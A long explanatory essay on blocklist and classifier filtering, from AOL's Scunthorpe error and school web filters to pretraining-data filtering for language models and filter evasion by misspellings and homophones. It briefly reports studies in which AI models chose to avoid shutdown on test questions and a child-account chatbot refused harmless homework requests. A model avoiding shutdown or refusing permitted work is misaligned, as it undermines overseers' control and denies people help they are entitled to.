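# What decades of blocklist filtering teach about filtering training data for AI

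## What is a blocklist, and where does filtering happen when an AI model is trained?

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or web addresses. Software compares each page, message or user name with the list, and removes any match or flags it for a closer check. Internet companies have used blocklists since the 1990s to keep obscenity and spam off their services. Developers of AI models now use them too, along with classifiers (models that score how well a text fits a category), to decide which text a model learns from.

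The best-known failure of a blocklist happened in April 1996. America Online (AOL), an internet provider, had just entered the British market, and its sign-up software refused customers from Scunthorpe, a steel town in northern England, because the name's second to fifth letters spell a vulgar word. According to *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016), AOL's support staff told a customer who asked for help that the town was now "Sconthorpe". A spokeswoman confirmed it to the local newspaper: "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense." Within days, a contributor to the RISKS Digest (1996), a mailing list about computer failures, pointed out that the new spelling contains the same vulgarity in French.

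Engineers still call it the Scunthorpe problem when a filter blocks innocent text because of a string of letters inside it. In 2019 the ride-hailing company Lyft rejected new customers because of their real names, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* attributes to the same cause.

### Matching letters, words and addresses

AOL's software used substring matching, which looks for a forbidden string anywhere in a text, even inside a longer word. This method is the crudest and the hardest to evade. It typically overblocks, which means it removes material that the filter was not meant to remove. Whole-word matching counts a string only where spaces or punctuation surround it. It lets "Scunthorpe" through, but it also underblocks, which means it misses material the filter was meant to catch, such as an obscenity run together with the next word.

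Neither method takes account of what a word means. In late 1995 AOL banned the word "breast", then dropped the ban after several days of protest by breast cancer patients, according to *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995), an item in an American Civil Liberties Union bulletin. Whole-word matching would not have helped the patients, because they were using the banned word itself.

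An address list blocks pages by the site they come from, regardless of their text, so one wrong entry can remove thousands of pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes how the developers of RefinedWeb, a collection of web text for training language models, reused a list that someone else had compiled for universities to block on their networks. It contained about 4.6 million sites, nearly all of them pornographic. The developers ran it over a sample of 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. They checked by hand every address with more than 4,000 matches and found blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among them. Fewer than a hundred sites were on the list by mistake, but they were large and accounted for a significant share of the matched pages.

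The same developers also scored the words inside each web address, and they chose the matching method by how clearly a word indicated pornography. Unmistakably pornographic terms triggered a ban as substrings, meaning even inside a longer word. Terms such as "porn" had to appear as whole words. Milder ones such as "sex" or "webcam" counted only when at least two of them appeared together, which spared medical and legal sites. The developers kept "ass" off the substring list because it occurs in "massachusetts". They did not apply any word list to the text of the pages, because the list behind an earlier corpus, C4, had removed medical and legal writing.

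To build a classifier instead of a blocklist, developers collect example texts, label each one as belonging to the target category or not, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then gives each new text a score, and the developers choose the threshold score at which they act. The pipeline behind *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual training corpus, treats a page as English if a language classifier scores it at 0.65 or higher, and about 40% of pages meet that threshold. Because the score depends on many features of the text together, a classifier can in principle distinguish an oncology leaflet from pornography that shares some of its vocabulary, but whether it does depends on the training examples and their labels.

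### The path of a web page into a model

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the web. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public archive of repeated web snapshots, rather than crawl the web from scratch.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for most of the steps between web crawl and training mix. The developers took 104 Common Crawl snapshots and reduced the pages to plain text. They then used a list of web addresses to remove spam and adult sites. Simple rules removed documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, a list of common spam phrases removed more, and a language classifier kept only English. The developers next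 removed copies and near-copies, a step called deduplication. One classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, including "Adult Content", and another sorted them by quality. The developers drew the final training mix from the resulting groups, taking more from the higher-quality groups.

| Stage | What acts | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | nothing yet | 252.6 billion |
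| First filtering | address list, phrase list, simple rules, language classifier | 38.8 billion |
| Deduplication | comparison of texts | 9.7 billion |
| Sorting and mixing | topic and quality classifiers | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty survives. Most of the rest is removed for reasons unrelated to safety, and a safety filter's share can be tiny by comparison, as the 0.73% for RefinedWeb's address list suggests. A "quality" filter keeps text that resembles a chosen reference, so it can remove good pages that don't. For *Olmo 3*, the reference consisted of conversations with AI assistants, instruction-following examples and a set of plain-language explanations.

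The steps are ordered by how much computing they need. Looking up an address or a string takes almost none, so it comes first, and the judgements that need more come later, when fewer documents remain. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes the same sequence. The developers first block malicious sites. At the end, language models they adapted for the purpose score each document on measures such as factual accuracy, grammar and safety.

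After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of text, and they do much of their safety work at this stage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers filtered the corpus before pretraining, then trained a second copy of the model on examples of the principles it should follow and merged what that copy had learned into the final model. Fine-tuning can teach a model to decline a question whose answer it learned in pretraining, while filtering the corpus is meant to keep it from learning the answer at all.

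### What safety filters look for

Offensive and sexual text is the oldest target of filtering and still the most common. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers remove only a small amount of harmful material before pretraining, using simple filters for particular web addresses or explicit profanity. The Beam developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, and they plan to add detection tailored to individual harms later. Lists of words and addresses work fairly well for offensive and sexual text because obscene pages tend to contain obscene words and to cluster on certain sites.

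Dangerous knowledge is harder to recognise, because a page on how a virus spreads between mammals may contain no rude words and may sit on a university's server. Such a page is dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate readers but could also help someone do serious harm. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed it, and trained models at Anthropic from scratch on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while useful capabilities held up. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a biology filter that applies a word list before the classifier. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that leading developers increasingly filter in this way, and that the bottleneck is getting enough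 accurate labels.

The newest target is text that might shape how a model behaves. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) separates this from the filtering of dangerous capabilities, since the text might be a science-fiction story rather than something obscene or useful to a criminal. The concern is that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people will do the same when told that it is an AI system. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with a two-stage blocklist aimed at general discussion of AI and at unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered corpus and compared it with one trained on the unfiltered corpus, using questions that offer an acceptable action and a tempting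 bad one, such as avoiding a shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Filtering therefore had a real effect on this multiple-choice test of fairly small models, but adding invented stories about well-behaved AI to an unfiltered corpus had a larger one, lowering the figure to 9%.

### Why a good filter can remove mostly harmless text

Two measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the target material that the filter removes, so low recall means underblocking. Precision is the share of the removed material that belonged to the target, so low precision means overblocking. Lowering a classifier's threshold removes more of the target, and usually more of everything else. Google's engineers faced the same trade-off with SafeSearch, a setting that hides sexual results. In 2004 it turned out to be hiding the Sussex Archaeological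 Society, whose name contains "sex". The engineer Matt Cutts answered that people who switch it on "are mostly OK with us being on the conservative side", as Smith reports.

A filter can have high recall and still have low precision. Suppose 1,000 documents in a set of one million are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It removes 980 of the harmful documents, but it also removes 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Only 980 of the 10,970 documents removed are harmful, so precision is about 9%, and the filter removes roughly ten harmless documents for every harmful one.

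The general formula needs the recall $r$, the false-positive rate $f$ and the prevalence $p$, the share of all documents that belong to the target:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

The top of the fraction is the target material removed, and the bottom is everything removed. When the target is rare, $1-p$ is close to 1, and precision exceeds one half only if the false-positive rate is smaller than $p\,r$, which is roughly the prevalence. If one document in ten thousand is target material, the filter must wrongly remove fewer than about one in ten thousand harmless documents to reach that precision. The table keeps recall at 98%.

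| Prevalence of the target | Precision if 1% of harmless text is removed | Precision if 0.1% is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

The filter in the example discards only about 1% of the corpus. Applied to the 9.7 billion documents that *Olmo 3* had left after deduplication, it would remove about 97 million harmless ones and still leave more than 9.5 billion. But false positives are not spread evenly across subjects. A filter for sexual text wrongly removes documents about sex education and medicine far more often than documents about gardening, so a loss that looks trivial across the whole corpus can be large in subjects close to the target.

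Putting a word list in front of a classifier improves precision by raising the prevalence of targets among the documents the classifier checks. Suppose the list passes 950,000 of the million documents without further checks and sends 50,000 to the classifier, including all 1,000 targets. Prevalence among those 50,000 is 2% instead of 0.1%. A classifier with the same error rates now removes 980 targets and 490 harmless documents, so precision rises from 9% to 67%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the harmless documents sent to the classifier share the target's vocabulary and are the hardest to classify correctly. Any target that uses none of the listed words also stays in the data, because the classifier never checks it.

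### Who notices a mistake

The arithmetic is the same for a chat room and a training corpus, but errors are much easier to discover in a chat room, where a blocked user can complain or try another spelling. The customer from Scunthorpe knew at once that something was wrong and asked AOL about it. Breast cancer patients could use the word "breast" again within days, although AOL had never published its list.

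No user is involved when a filter drops a document from a training corpus. The page stays online, and its author isn't told. The corpus need not shrink either. Tice and colleagues replaced the dropped documents with repeat copies of documents that had passed, so the filtered and unfiltered corpora both came to 550 billion tokens. A person who later gets a poor answer from the model can't tell whether a filter removed the relevant pages or nobody ever wrote them. RefinedWeb's developers found the blogging platforms on their address list only because they checked it, and they checked only addresses with more than 4,000 matches.

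The silence also makes evasion less of a problem than it was for older filters, since the author of an ordinary web page has no reason to disguise it from a training pipeline. Fraudulent sites are one exception. They may break up explicit words in their addresses to escape this kind of filter, so RefinedWeb's developers used substring matching for the most explicit terms.

To find out what a filter removed, a developer has to keep the discarded documents and read a sample of them. Finding out how the removal affected the model takes much more computing, because the developer has to train the model twice, once with the filter and once without it. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, even though their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

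## How much harmless material did web filters block, and what did stricter settings gain?

In December 2000 President Bill Clinton signed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which requires schools and libraries that take federal subsidies for internet access to use web filters. The filters must stop all users from seeing obscene pictures and child pornography, and stop minors from seeing sexual pictures that are "harmful to minors". Heins, Cho and Feldman, three critics of the law, pointed out in *Internet Filters* (2006), a survey of filter tests, that no software can predict what a court would find obscene. Schools and libraries instead bought commercial products that sort websites into categories such as "adult" and block text as well as pictures, although the law covers only pictures.

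The American Library Association and the American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2001 over the law's library provisions. Nobody challenged its school provisions. Three federal judges heard that vendors built their lists by using software to search the web for suspicious words, then sorting the results mostly automatically. Each day between 10,000 and 30,000 new pages joined the vendors' queues for human review, and a vendor had between eight and a few dozen people to review them. The judges listed dozens of harmless sites that the filters blocked, including a fly-fishing site that a product called Bess had classed as pornography. *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling*, their 2002 judgment, also records the testimony of a teenager who could find information about her own sexuality only on a public library's computers. The judges struck down the library provisions.

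In June 2003 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four of the nine justices, compared filtering to a librarian's choice of which books to buy. He added that wrongly blocked pages raised no constitutional problem, because any adult could ask a librarian to switch the filter off. Two more justices voted to uphold the law, partly because adults had that option. Justice David Souter, dissenting, thought filtering was closer to "buying an encyclopedia and then cutting out pages".

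### Two ways to count mistakes

Both sides in the library case brought error rates to court, and the rates differed widely. Cory Finnell, an expert for the government, used the filter logs of three public libraries to check the websites they had blocked. According to Heins and colleagues, he judged that 53 of 836 blocked sites in Tacoma, Washington, or 6%, had been blocked by mistake. His figures for Greenville and Westerville were 9% and 15%. Geoffrey Nunberg, an expert for the libraries, replied that Finnell had counted each site once, however many of its pages people had requested. When Nunberg counted page requests, more than half of the blocks in Tacoma and Westerville were mistakes.

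Finnell and Nunberg both measured the share of blocked material that the filter should have let through, which is one minus precision. This figure is little use to someone looking for a particular subject. A filter could be right about 94 of every 100 sites it blocks and still block half of all pages on birth control, because those pages are a tiny part of the web. To find out what a reader loses, a tester has to collect harmless pages on a subject and count how many the filter blocks.

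The measured error rate depends heavily on the subjects of the pages tested. Heins and colleagues predicted that a sample rich in pages on birth control would produce a much higher error rate than one rich in pages on children's toys. *Targeted and Troublesome* (2023), a study of tracking and advertising on children's websites, reports that DNS0 Kids, a filtering service for children, blocked ten of 2,004 such sites, or 0.5%. Six of the ten contained pirated videos. A test that uses only children's sites will miss most of a filter's errors.

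Filters also tended to make fewer mistakes on popular sites. When a library district later paid Resnick, a University of Michigan professor, to assess its filter, he found that it made fewer mistakes on the sites patrons visited than on sites drawn at random. He expected this because vendors have more reason to classify popular sites correctly. Benjamin Edelman, an expert for the libraries in the CIPA case, had found that filters also missed more pornography on less popular sites. Four filters blocked an average of 86% of the first hundred Google results for "free adult sex", but only 79% of results 701 to 795.

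### The Kaiser study

The most careful measurement of the period was *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, which Richardson, Resnick and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in December 2002. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, paid for the work.

To imitate a teenager's searches, the researchers took 24 frequently used health terms from the logs of two search engines. Six were unrelated to sex (such as diabetes), six involved sexual body parts (such as breast cancer), six concerned sexual health (such as preventing pregnancy), and six were controversial (such as abortion). They added six terms for pornography, entered all 30 into six popular search engines, and collected 3,987 sites. Two raters each examined 60% of the sites, so some had two ratings. They classed a site as pornographic if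 it showed genitals or a sexual act, seemed designed to arouse, and had no apparent educational or scientific purpose. They found 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 that were neither. The researchers also took 586 health sites from the teenage sections of Yahoo's and Google's directories, bringing the total to 3,053 health sites.

They tested six products that schools and libraries commonly used, each at three settings, and also AOL's parental controls for the home. The least restrictive setting was meant to block only pornography. The intermediate one added subjects such as nudity, illegal drugs and weapons. As Richardson and Resnick explain in *See No Evil*, the foundation's report on the study, the most restrictive setting covered every category that a school or library might plausibly block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating.

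The table gives averages for the six products. Its last column covers harmless sites that came up in searches for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay".

| Setting | Pornography blocked | All health sites blocked | Harmless results blocked for the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% | about 10% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% | 20–27% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% | 50–60% |

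The choice of product made little difference. At the least restrictive setting, products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites and between 84% and 90% of pornography.

The first row is a good result for filters. A student looking up diabetes would hardly have noticed the filter, and the researchers thought that spelling mistakes and poor search skills hindered teenagers more than the software did. David Burt, a spokesman for the filter vendor N2H2, was right about most health topics at that setting when he told Women's eNews, in *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (2002), that filters only "block a little of what they're not supposed to block".

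Heins and colleagues objected that blocking 1.4% of health sites could still mean blocking thousands, and that some of these might hold information found nowhere else. The number of blocked sites matters less than it seems, since a reader needs only a few good pages on a subject. The 10% blocked in sexual-health searches is harder to dismiss, because about 40% of American adolescents had searched for a sexual-health topic online, often with questions they did not want to ask an adult.

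At the most restrictive setting the losses grew with closeness to sex. CBS News' *Internet Filters Can Work* lists the shares of sites blocked by topic:

| Topic | Sites blocked at the most restrictive setting |
|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 6.9% |
| Sexually transmitted diseases | 23% |
| Pregnancy | 32% |
| Birth control | 35% |
| Safe sex | 50% |
| Condoms | 55% |

At the strictest setting, the average product blocked 24% of health sites but a far smaller share of breast cancer sites. Seven years earlier, AOL had banned the word "breast" outright. Burt acknowledged that filters used to block breast cancer information and said that they no longer did so by accident. Vendors had evidently learned to handle that word, at least, but their products still disagreed about which sites to block. At the strictest setting, 63% of health sites were blocked by at least one product, as were 91% of safe-sex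 sites.

### What a stricter setting cost

Moving from the least to the most restrictive setting raised the blocking of pornography by four percentage points and the blocking of health sites by 22.6. To turn these into numbers of sites, multiply each by the size of its sample, which was 516 pornographic sites and 3,053 health sites:

$$\frac{\text{extra health sites lost}}{\text{extra pornographic sites blocked}} = \frac{3053 \times 0.226}{516 \times 0.04} \approx \frac{690}{21} \approx 33$$

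The strictest setting blocked about 33 more health sites for each additional pornographic site it caught. Most of that overblocking came with the second step up in strictness.

| Change of setting | Extra health sites lost | Extra pornographic sites blocked | Health sites lost per extra pornographic site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive to intermediate | 110 | 15 | 7 |
| Intermediate to most restrictive | 580 | 5 | over 100 |

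The last ratio is rough because it rests on a gain of one percentage point between two rounded figures. All the ratios also depend on the mix of sites in the sample. With equal numbers of health and pornographic sites, the strictest setting would block between five and six extra health sites for each extra pornographic one. But the researchers' sample had more health sites because they ran more health searches, and the mix in a school library is probably even more lopsided. In the researchers' sample, the least restrictive setting blocked about 43 health sites and 449 pornographic ones. The most restrictive blocked more health sites than pornographic ones, about 733 compared with 470.

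Stricter settings blocked little additional pornography because they work by switching on more categories, such as dating or tobacco. The lists for those categories contain pornography only where the vendor has miscategorized a site. Lowering a classifier's threshold, by contrast, catches more of the material it targets.

The four extra points also did little to stop anyone looking for pornography. Suppose a search returns ten pornographic sites and the filter has the same chance of blocking each one. At a blocking rate of 87%, the chance that at least one gets through is 75%, and at 91% it is still 61%. Filters are more useful against accidental exposure, where a child comes across a single page, but even there the benefit is uncertain. *Filters and Filtering*, a resource page from the American Library Association, which opposes mandatory filters, quotes a study by Przybylski and Nash, who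 expected filters to shield young adolescents from upsetting experiences online and found that they did not. Chestnut (2025) argues for filters in *Parents' Survey*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but tells parents not to rely on them because children can bypass them or use devices without them.

Some of the 24% was blocked deliberately. If a school chooses to block "sex education", its filter is working as intended when it blocks Planned Parenthood. A 2003 test by two campaign groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Online Policy Group, helps to separate mistakes from policy. The groups searched for topics from the school curricula of three states, ran the results through Bess and another filter, SurfControl, and examined random samples of about 300 pages. According to Heins and colleagues, they judged that Bess had put 30% of the pages it blocked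 in the wrong category, and SurfControl between 55% and 66%. Only 1% of the pages that Bess blocked, and 3% of those that SurfControl blocked at one of its stricter settings, were of a kind that CIPA required schools to block. Most of what Bess blocked beyond CIPA's requirements was therefore correctly categorised, in categories that somebody had chosen to block. The testers opposed filtering and made these judgements themselves, but even a generous allowance for bias would leave a large gap between what the law required and what the filters blocked.

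### Which settings schools chose

Kaiser's researchers telephoned 20 school districts and library systems to ask how they had set their filters. The school districts among them taught about half a million students, and only one used the least restrictive setting, according to *Internet Filters Block Many Useful Sites, Study Finds* (Schwartz, 2002). The sample is small, but it suggests that few schools used the setting in the most favourable row of Kaiser's table. In another Kaiser survey, which PBS NewsHour cited in *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002), nearly half of the 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked for health information online had been blocked from a site they considered harmless.

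Libraries seem to have been more restrained. A 2005 Rhode Island survey, which Heins and colleagues summarise, found that most of the state's libraries blocked only sex, nudity and adult content, and that four also blocked categories such as gambling and games. The Supreme Court had relied on visitors being able to have the filter switched off, but this safeguard was working poorly, as more than a third of the library directors did not tell visitors about this option, or even that there was a filter.

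Schools had a reason to choose strict settings, because a child who reaches a pornographic site can cause a scandal, while one who can't find a page on contraception usually causes no trouble for anyone in charge. One school administrator in Virginia said in 1998 that it would be "politically disastrous" not to filter. The government can also refuse subsidies to a district that fails to filter pornography, but there is no penalty for filtering too much, according to The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), an investigation of American school filters.

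### Filters in British homes and in advertising

From late 2013, the largest British internet providers offered new home customers a filter that was on unless they declined it. Private companies, rather than schools, now chose the settings, and the filters applied to adults as well as children. Within weeks, journalists found that some of these filters blocked sex-education sites and services for victims of sexual abuse, the same kinds of pages that American school filters blocked in 2002.

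Advertisers kept using plain word lists. A company that buys advertising space through automated auctions can supply a list of words, and the buying software withholds its advertisements from any page that contains one of them. Readers can still open the page, but the publisher loses income and so has less reason to cover the subject. Around 2019 many of these lists included words such as "lesbian", which cut off advertising from ordinary LGBTQ news. In the spring of 2020 many advertisers added "coronavirus", when much of the news was about the pandemic. The best-known estimates of how many harmless articles lost advertising came from a company that sold an alternative to keyword lists, so they deserve less trust than Kaiser's figures.

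### American schools twenty years later

In 2024 The Markup, a technology news organisation, published an analysis of filter records from 16 school districts in 11 states. The filters had logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month, including advertisements and other parts of pages that a student might not notice were missing. In the 13 districts that also disclosed the categories of blocked material, games and social media ranked near the top. Pornography and nudity did not make the top ten in any of these districts, and reached the top twenty in only two.

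Students probably try to open far more games than pornography at school, so this ranking doesn't show that the filters were bad at stopping pornography. The categories that districts chose to block are better evidence. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) reports that eight of the 13 districts blocked sites labelled "sex education" or "abortion", and nine blocked at least some sites labelled as health.

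The clearest case was Rockwood, a school district near St. Louis, Missouri. Its filter, ContentKeeper, has a category called "human sexuality", which in practice contains LGBTQ advocacy groups, support services, dating sites and entertainment news. Nearly 50 sites in this category appeared in the district's records, and none hosted pornographic images. Rockwood's younger students could open sites of organisations opposed to LGBTQ rights but not the website of the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people. The district had unblocked the Trevor Project for high-school students after individual requests, but its policy was to block a category first and unblock sites only for a good educational reason.

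The Markup's figures cannot be compared with Kaiser's 24% because its reporters had no error rate. They counted what people tried to open and did not test a fixed sample of health pages. They also started with the 15 districts that had banned the most library books, so the sample is a poor guide to the average American school. Some blocks affected only guests on a school's network. The individual cases are more reliable than the totals because the reporters checked with districts and students before describing a site as blocked for students.

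Some repairs worked. In 2011 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) began pressing vendors to drop their LGBTQ categories, and two, Lightspeed and iboss, did. Seattle's filter still had such a category, but the district left it switched off. In Katy, Texas, a student appealed to the school board and got the "human sexuality" category unblocked for high schools. The ACLU also won a case against a Missouri district that blocked supportive LGBTQ sites while allowing hostile ones, but more than a decade later the Rockwood district, 150 miles away, was doing the same. Its chief information officer had not heard of the case.

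Scott Hansen, the chief technology officer for schools in Manatee County, Florida, told The Markup that early filters "were all terrible" and that the popular ones now sort websites well. He may be right about the sorting, but his district still blocked sex-education sites for teachers as well as students. More accurate sorting would not change that, because the district had chosen to block that category.

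Albuquerque, New Mexico, shows how much a district's choices can matter. From January 2022 to August 2023, its usual filter, GoGuardian, blocked an average of 4,335 network requests a day, according to *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine*. For part of the summer of 2023 the district switched to Blocksi, which blocked more than 137,000 a day, over thirty times as many. It went back to GoGuardian on most devices after three months. The two filters may have been set up quite differently, so the increase may not contradict Kaiser's finding that the product matters less than the setting, which came from comparing products at matching settings. One page can generate many requests, so the count exaggerates how many pages students lost.

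About 70% of teachers and about 70% of students said that filters get in the way of schoolwork, according to a national survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group (The Markup, *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows*, 2025). In the survey The Markup had cited a year earlier, 57% of teachers said so. About half of the teachers in the newer survey said their schools blocked information on sexual orientation and reproductive health. These are impressions, and people remember blocked pages better than pages that opened, but they match the categories in the districts' records.

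Students without a good connection at home have fewer ways around a block. Caroline Richardson, the Kaiser study's lead author, worried in 2002 that the poor families who relied on library computers also had the least access to health care. In the earlier survey, 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said filters could make assignments harder, compared with 50% in schools with less poverty.

By 2026 a student might ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine, and chatbot restrictions made errors similar to those of web filters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) describes tests of the restrictions on a child's account. Very little unsuitable material got through, apart from some health advice and mildly sexual text that avoided explicit terms. But the system also refused harmless requests about anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs,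 and ways to avoid being hacked. It overblocked most when a request contained a word associated with a restricted category, even if the educational purpose was plain. The researchers thought a reliable summary would sometimes have helped the child more than a refusal.

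## How did users get around word lists, and how did the filters respond?

A student whose school blocks a page on contraception can't change the page's wording. People who write emails and posts can change theirs. Early spam filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "FREE Offer", and spammers soon switched to "V1agra" and "FREEE Offer", according to *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), a trade magazine article. Similar exchanges have since taken place on many services, and they usually go like this:

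1. The operator of a filter blocks a term.
2. Writers replace it with a misspelling, a soundalike or an unrelated word that their readers will understand.
3. The operator notices and adds the replacement to the list.
4. The new entry also matches text by people who meant nothing by it.
5. Writers pick another replacement, and so do some of the people whose harmless text the filter blocked.

The fourth step blocks more innocent text for some replacements than for others. Hardly anyone writes "V1agra" innocently, so an operator can block it and lose almost no legitimate text. But some TikTok users write "corn" for "porn", and an operator who blocks "corn" will block recipes. As a list grows, writers therefore move from misspellings to ordinary words, where lists work worst.

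### Spam filters that learned new spellings

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes the roughly six months that Graham, a programmer, spent writing rules to recognise spam. He found that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and only 1.2% of his ordinary mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more real mail. He considered blocking real mail about ten times as bad as letting spam through.

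He then let software choose the words. He gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones, and it counted how often each word occurred in each pile. If a word occurs $b$ times in $n_b$ spam messages and $g$ times in $n_g$ ordinary ones, its spam probability is

$$p = \frac{b/n_b}{b/n_b + 2g/n_g}$$

The 2 makes each ordinary use count double, which protects real mail. Graham also kept every value between 0.01 and 0.99. For each new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose values are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

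$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

The filter treats the message as spam if $P$ is above 0.9. Words that are rare in spam, such as "tonight", lower $P$, so an email from a friend can mention sex and still get through.

With this method, a disguised spelling soon works against the spammer. If "viagra" has occurred 300 times in the 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in the 4,000 ordinary ones, its value is about 0.94, which multiplies the odds of spam by 15. If "v1agra" has occurred only five times, always in spam, it gets the maximum value of 0.99 and multiplies the odds by 99. Nobody has to think of the new spelling in advance, because it counts as evidence once someone has marked a few messages that contain it as spam.

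On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no real messages. This test favoured the filter because he exchanged emails about programming languages that spam almost never mentioned. The one missed spam that he reproduced was full of programming terms.

Graham expected spammers to adapt. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the first formal account of filtering as a game between two adapting sides. The spammer in this game faces a filter much like Graham's. Each change to a message carries a penalty, such as the effort of finding a synonym, and each delivered message has a value. The spammer finds the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them if that penalty is less than the value of delivery.

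The filter can run the same calculation. When a message looks innocent, the filter estimates the chance that a spammer produced it by making the easiest changes to an obvious spam, and uses that estimate to classify the message. In experiments on spam, this filter greatly outperformed one trained in the usual way.

The model assumes that the spammer knows exactly how the filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic, but they showed that an attacker can test messages on a simple filter and learn enough to evade it. Keeping a filter secret therefore delays evasion but does not prevent it.

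In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton asked whether the contest between spammers and filter owners can stabilize. It can if neither side gains from another move. The filter's owner stops tightening the filter when a stricter one would block a lot of real mail and little extra spam, and the spammer stops disguising messages further when the disguised version would no longer sell anything.

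### Banned hashtags on Instagram

In 2012, after critical press coverage, Instagram stopped returning results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied the aftermath in *#thyghgapp* (2016), using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They found an average of about 40 variant spellings for each of 17 restricted tags, and the variants became more complex over time. Participation in and support for pro-eating-disorder content were 15% to 30% higher in the groups that used the variants. Posts with variant tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

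The study shows that the ban failed to break up the community, but it can't establish the university headline's further claim that banning words "makes it worse". Instagram grew enormously in those years, which would have raised engagement anyway. People who bothered to learn a new spelling were probably also the most committed to begin with, so their posts might have been just as extreme without a ban.

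It is also unclear whether Instagram should have moderated less. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compares discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok. People expressed worries and looked for support in similar ways on all three, but X, which had weaker moderation, also had closed circles of users who amplified each other's pro-anorexia posts. The three platforms differ in many other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that stricter moderation helps. It is compatible with Chancellor's results, because a platform can moderate strictly without relying on a list of tags.

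Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied more than two million posts in a follow-up, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, and found that variant spellings became more frequent and moved further from the original. Newcomers drove the change, and posts with more extreme spellings received more likes. Changing one letter would have been enough to get past an exact match, so users evidently had another reason to go further. The spellings had become a sign of belonging. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes far-right TikTok accounts that use codes both to avoid moderation and to mark who belongs to the group. Because such codes also mark membership, users may keep using them even if the filter is removed.

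By 2018, some users were avoiding hashtags and other written clues that linked their posts to eating disorders, according to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018). Without those clues, a word filter has nothing to match. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that altered spellings persist in short videos, but that images and sound now carry part of the message.

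Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable and first showing links to organisations that offer help, or suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box. Her study did not test these proposals.

### Homophones on Sina Weibo

Written Chinese allows more substitutions than English does, because many characters share each sound. Users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, wrote "river crab" to mean censorship. The phrase sounds almost the same as the Chinese word for "harmonise", which was already slang for censoring. But censors can add a substitute like this to their list once it becomes popular.

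Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, tested whether software could avoid this by varying the substitute. Their program replaced each censored word with a homophone made of common characters, picked at random from the 20 highest-scoring candidates. They took 608 posts that Weibo had once censored, posted each twice from new accounts, once in its original wording and once with homophones, and watched the posts for 48 hours.

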